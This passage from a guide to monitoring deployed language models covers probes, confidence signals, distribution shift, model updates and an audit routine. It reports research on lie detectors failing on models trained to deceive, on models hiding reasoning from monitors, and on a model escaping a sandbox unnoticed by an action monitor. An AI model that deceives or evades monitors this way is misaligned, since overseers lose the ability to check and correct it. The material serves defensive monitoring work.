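| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Raw activations do best on familiar questions. On new questions in the same format, the lookback ratio does slightly better than raw activations, and both beat internal variance. Internal variance, the compressed input, does best only when the format changes, probably because a probe with three weights can't learn much that is specific to one format. But compressing the input to a single number is risky, because training then mainly decides whether high values count as suspicious, and the right choice can reverse between formats. Entropy alone scored 0.42 on new formats, worse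 than chance. The ranking of the inputs also changed considerably on Gemma 3 12B, so a deployer can't simply copy the best one from this table.

Srey and colleagues also trained a probe on 256 graded claims from short biographies written by Qwen3-8B. On biographies of the same kind, the probe had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for token entropy, which needs no training. On eight other sets of texts, about subjects such as artworks, cities and films, the probe averaged 0.62 and entropy 0.68. A deployer that tested only on such biographies would have picked the probe, which did worse than entropy on seven of the eight other sets.

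The pattern is similar for code. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two open models write programs and then judge, with a single "Yes" or "No", whether each program was correct. They trained some probes to predict whether a program would pass its tests, and others to predict whether the model's verdict was right. They trained each probe on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on programs in another. The confidence columns use the probability of "Yes" for predicting whether a program is correct, and the probability of the chosen word for predicting whether a verdict is right.

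| Model and target | Probe, same language | Probe, new language | Confidence, same language | Confidence, new language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, program | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| gpt-oss-20b, program | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, verdict | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.644 | 0.643 |
| gpt-oss-20b, verdict | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.542 | 0.536 |

The probes lost between 0.09 and 0.17, while output confidence lost almost nothing. For gpt-oss programs, the shift eliminated the probe's lead over confidence. For verdicts, the probes stayed ahead despite their losses because confidence had been so weak to begin with. The signal that loses less under a shift is therefore not necessarily the better one, so a deployer needs scores for both on the new data.

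Performance fell more when the task changed. When Campos and colleagues trained Qwen's verdict probe on algorithm puzzles and applied it to practical programming tasks, its AUROC was 0.48, compared with 0.64 for a probe trained on the practical tasks. The program probe transferred much better (0.66, compared with 0.69 for one trained on those tasks), apparently because it mostly detected hard problems. In a new language, every method they tried had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.64 at separating correct from incorrect programs for the same problem. A deployer can still use such a probe to find questions that need checking, but it would be a poor way to choose between two answers to the same question.

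Campos and colleagues also tried a compressed input. They searched for six directions in the activations that controlled the verdict. To do this, they copied parts of one program's activations into the run for another and checked whether the "Yes" or "No" changed accordingly. For Qwen, a probe on these six directions kept an AUROC of 0.73 on verdicts in a new language, about 0.04 better than the best alternative that did not use such directions. Probes on six random directions reached only 0.48 to 0.61, so reducing the number of inputs isn't enough without choosing the right directions. For gpt-oss, the method gave no reliable advantage.

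### Longer inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts, but also tested them on long prompts with attacks hidden among whole code repositories. The ordinary prompts in the long test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
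| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention-weighted, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging fails because a 100-token attack is only about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely changes the average. Taking the highest score instead causes more false alarms as prompts get longer. If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold by accident, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt. The ten-token window is a compromise that a single odd token can't easily trigger and the rest of the prompt can't dilute.

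Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The window probe did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts. However, it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs varied training data as well as a suitable design.

A probe that reads a single token after the answer avoids the averaging problem, but a longer input can still change the activations at that token. If the analysts switch from 20,000-token extracts to whole annual reports, the deployer can take graded questions, place each extract inside its full report, and replay the old answer to see how length alone affects the score. It should then have the model answer each question again, because a longer document also contains more wrong figures the model could choose.

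### Prompts and personas

A small change to the prompt can make a probe work less well even if the model's accuracy stays the same. Srey and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B multiple-choice questions in three ways: for the answer only, for one sentence of reasoning first, or for step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning did not lower accuracy, but probes generally worked worst with the single sentence, and longer reasoning recovered only part of the loss. The researchers suspect that one-sentence explanations are formulaic and carry little information about whether the answer is right. On competition maths, however, reasoning improved both Gemma's answers and the probes. A deployer that adds "explain briefly" to its prompt should test the probe again.

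Telling a model to play a role can distort both its answers and the readings of truth probes, which are linear probes meant to separate true statements from false ones. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Aniket Ghosh (2026) told models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models accepted 41 to 89% of that period's false beliefs as true, compared with 3 to 6% without the role. The probes' readings for these beliefs also moved towards "true".

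When a chat model plays a scholar of 1500, a probe meant to detect truth may give "the Sun goes round the Earth" a good score. A likely reason is that truth and the speaker's opinion are hard to tell apart in ordinary training data. The model normally writes as an assistant that tries to be correct, so the claims the assistant would make are mostly true. A probe trained on such text can separate true claims from false ones by detecting either whether a claim is true or whether the speaker would make it. If it learned the second, it will give good scores to false claims that the scholar would make.

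*When role playing do models believe what they say* tests whether a probe tracks truth or the role the model is playing. It compares false statements that people of the role's period believed with false statements on the same topic that they did not believe. A probe that tracks truth should score both kinds alike, since both are false today. If only the statements believed at the time move towards "true", the probe is tracking the role.

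Aniket Ghosh also removed the truth directions from the activations, which reduced the effect of the role by only 0 to 13%. If a model accepted 60% of the old beliefs in the role and 5% outside it, a 13% reduction in the effect would still leave it accepting about 53% in the role. The probe therefore seems to detect something that accompanies the role but contributes little to the answers. Ghosh is less certain about this mechanism than about the effect, and tested only linear probes.

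Business prompts assign roles to the model. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that even a trait such as assertiveness has a different direction under different personas, and that probes vary in how well they work as a result. If the filings model has to write as a company's investor-relations officer, a probe trained on the default assistant might give an over-optimistic claim a low suspicion score because an officer in that role would make it. It is safest to train the probe on graded answers written in that role. The deployer can then test it on pairs of false claims, one flattering to the company and one unflattering.

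### Changes to the model

When the model changes, a deployer with access to the weights can start with a replay test, which runs the same 500 saved questions and answers through the old and new versions and compares the probe's scores. The text is identical, so any difference comes from the model. If the answers rank in nearly the same order but the scores are higher or lower overall, a new threshold may be enough. If the order has changed, the probe needs retraining. Replay can't show whether the new version makes different mistakes, so the deployer also has to grade some of the new version's own answers.

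Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, to save memory. The rounding changes every activation slightly. Many of these changes should cancel out when the probe adds up its inputs, but any that point consistently along the probe's direction will shift all the scores. Replay detects this shift in a few minutes. The deployer should also run it after any change of hosting company.

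Fine-tuning changes the weights on purpose, and its effects are harder to predict. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open models that had been prompted to lie, and found that the detectors worked better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to hold one belief and state another, every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse. A language model that read the models' written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand filings is a much milder change than training it to deceive, so the drop would probably be smaller, but good results before fine-tuning don't guarantee good results afterwards. Training a model against a monitor can also make that monitor unreliable.

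An entirely new model version usually makes the old probe worthless. If the new model's vectors have the same length as the old ones, the software will keep producing scores, but the probe's weights no longer match what the vectors represent. The old grades are also of limited use because they describe the old model's mistakes. If the new version is more accurate, the deployer has to reconsider the threshold, since most flags become false alarms when errors are rare.

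Deployers that rely on stated confidence face the same problem and cannot see the weights. A provider can change the model, its hidden instructions or its reasoning settings without changing the model's name. In Sánchez's tests, Fable 5 stated confidence below 90 far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model that stated confidence like Fable 5 began stating it like GPT-5.6 Sol after an update, the review queue would be nearly empty and the model would appear to have improved.

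To catch silent changes to the model, the deployer can keep 200 questions with known answers and run them every week with the same prompt. It should record accuracy, average stated confidence and the share of answers below the threshold, and run the set several times at the start to learn how much these vary by chance. If the provider offers dated model versions, using one makes silent changes less likely, but the provider will eventually retire it.

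### When written accounts reveal less

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. This includes detecting ordinary mistakes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The research paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

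One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. Because AISI explicitly instructed the models to leave topics out, the result doesn't show how often they omit things in normal use.

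Monitoring a model's actions instead of its writing also has limits. AISI tested whether a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, could break out of a restricted environment in a simulation with weak protections. A monitor checked only the model's actions. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, but 45% of the attempts it made succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

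These results weaken a model's written explanations more than its stated confidence. The deployer can check stated confidence against graded answers for each new version, whatever went on inside the model. An explanation is much harder to check, because a model that can calculate without writing anything down may leave steps out of its written working. The reviewer should therefore recalculate the result even when the working looks sound. A probe that reads the model's activations also needs testing after every change before the deployer relies on it.

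### A maintenance routine

Suppose the filings model gives 1,000 answers a week, about 200 of them wrong, and reviewers read the 100 that the monitor ranks as most suspect. Those reviews show how many of the flagged answers are wrong but give no information about the errors the monitor missed. The deployer therefore also needs to audit 50 answers a week, picked at random from all 1,000. Graders should not see the monitor's scores, because a high score could make them look harder for a mistake.

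Over four weeks, the audit yields 200 graded answers and about 40 errors. At an AUROC of 0.72, the margin of error is about ±0.10, which is small enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline. After 13 weeks, the audit has yielded 650 answers and about 130 errors, and the margin shrinks to ±0.05. If only 2% of answers were wrong, the same 650 would contain about 13 errors and the margin would be ±0.16. The deployer would then have to audit more answers or accept noticing problems late.

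An automatic grader can reduce the work if a person checks some of the claims in each new topic. When Srey and colleagues compared Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with human graders on 104 claims about books, it had marked every claim as correct, so an audit that relied on it would have found no errors.

The monitor scores every answer, so the deployer can track scores daily without grading anything. The deployer should record the flag rate and the median score, split by question type and input length, along with the exact prompt and model version. With 1,000 answers a week and a flag rate of 10%, chance alone will rarely take the weekly number of flags below 72 or above 128. Real traffic varies more, for instance when companies publish their annual results, so it is better to set the limits using data from several normal weeks. Unusual scores are a reason to grade more answers, but they are not proof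 of a fault. Scores may also stay steady when there is a fault, such as a search tool fetching the wrong company's accounts.

The deployer should retest the monitor before any planned change to the model, its precision, the prompt or the serving software goes live. It should also grade an extra batch of answers when a new type of question passes, say, 5% of traffic, or when the flag rate leaves its normal range. If the monitor still ranks answers as well as before, it needs only a new threshold and recalibration. If the ranking has worsened, the deployer should retrain the monitor on old and new answers together. Srey and colleagues found that most of a probe's performance came from the first 128 to 256 graded examples, so retraining takes a few hundred newly graded answers, or more if errors are rare. The deployer should keep some audit answers out of training to test the new probe.

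Before launch, the deployer should write down a rule for when to switch the monitor off, because nobody yet has a stake in defending a failing system. A simple rule compares the error rate among flagged answers with the rate in the audit sample. With a working monitor, about 49% of flagged answers and about 20% of audited ones are wrong. Suppose that after four weeks, 27% of 400 flagged answers and 22% of 200 audited ones are wrong. The 5-point difference has a margin of error of about ±7 points, so reviewers might do as well by picking answers at random. The deployer should then switch the monitor off until someone finds the cause.

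The probe is worth keeping only if it improves on the ranking from the cheaper signals alone. Every quarter, the deployer can use the audit answers to compare the ranking with and without the probe. With 650 answers, the margin of error on the difference is roughly ±0.02, so one quarter without a gain may be chance, but after two in a row the deployer should remove the probe and keep the other signals. The deployer should switch the probe off immediately after an untested model change, or if its scores are missing or constant.

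While the monitor is off, reviewers can use token probabilities or stated confidence to choose which answers to review if these signals have passed the same audit. Otherwise, they can review a random sample. The analysts also need to know that the monitor is off, because they will have learned to assume that an answer without a flag has passed a check.
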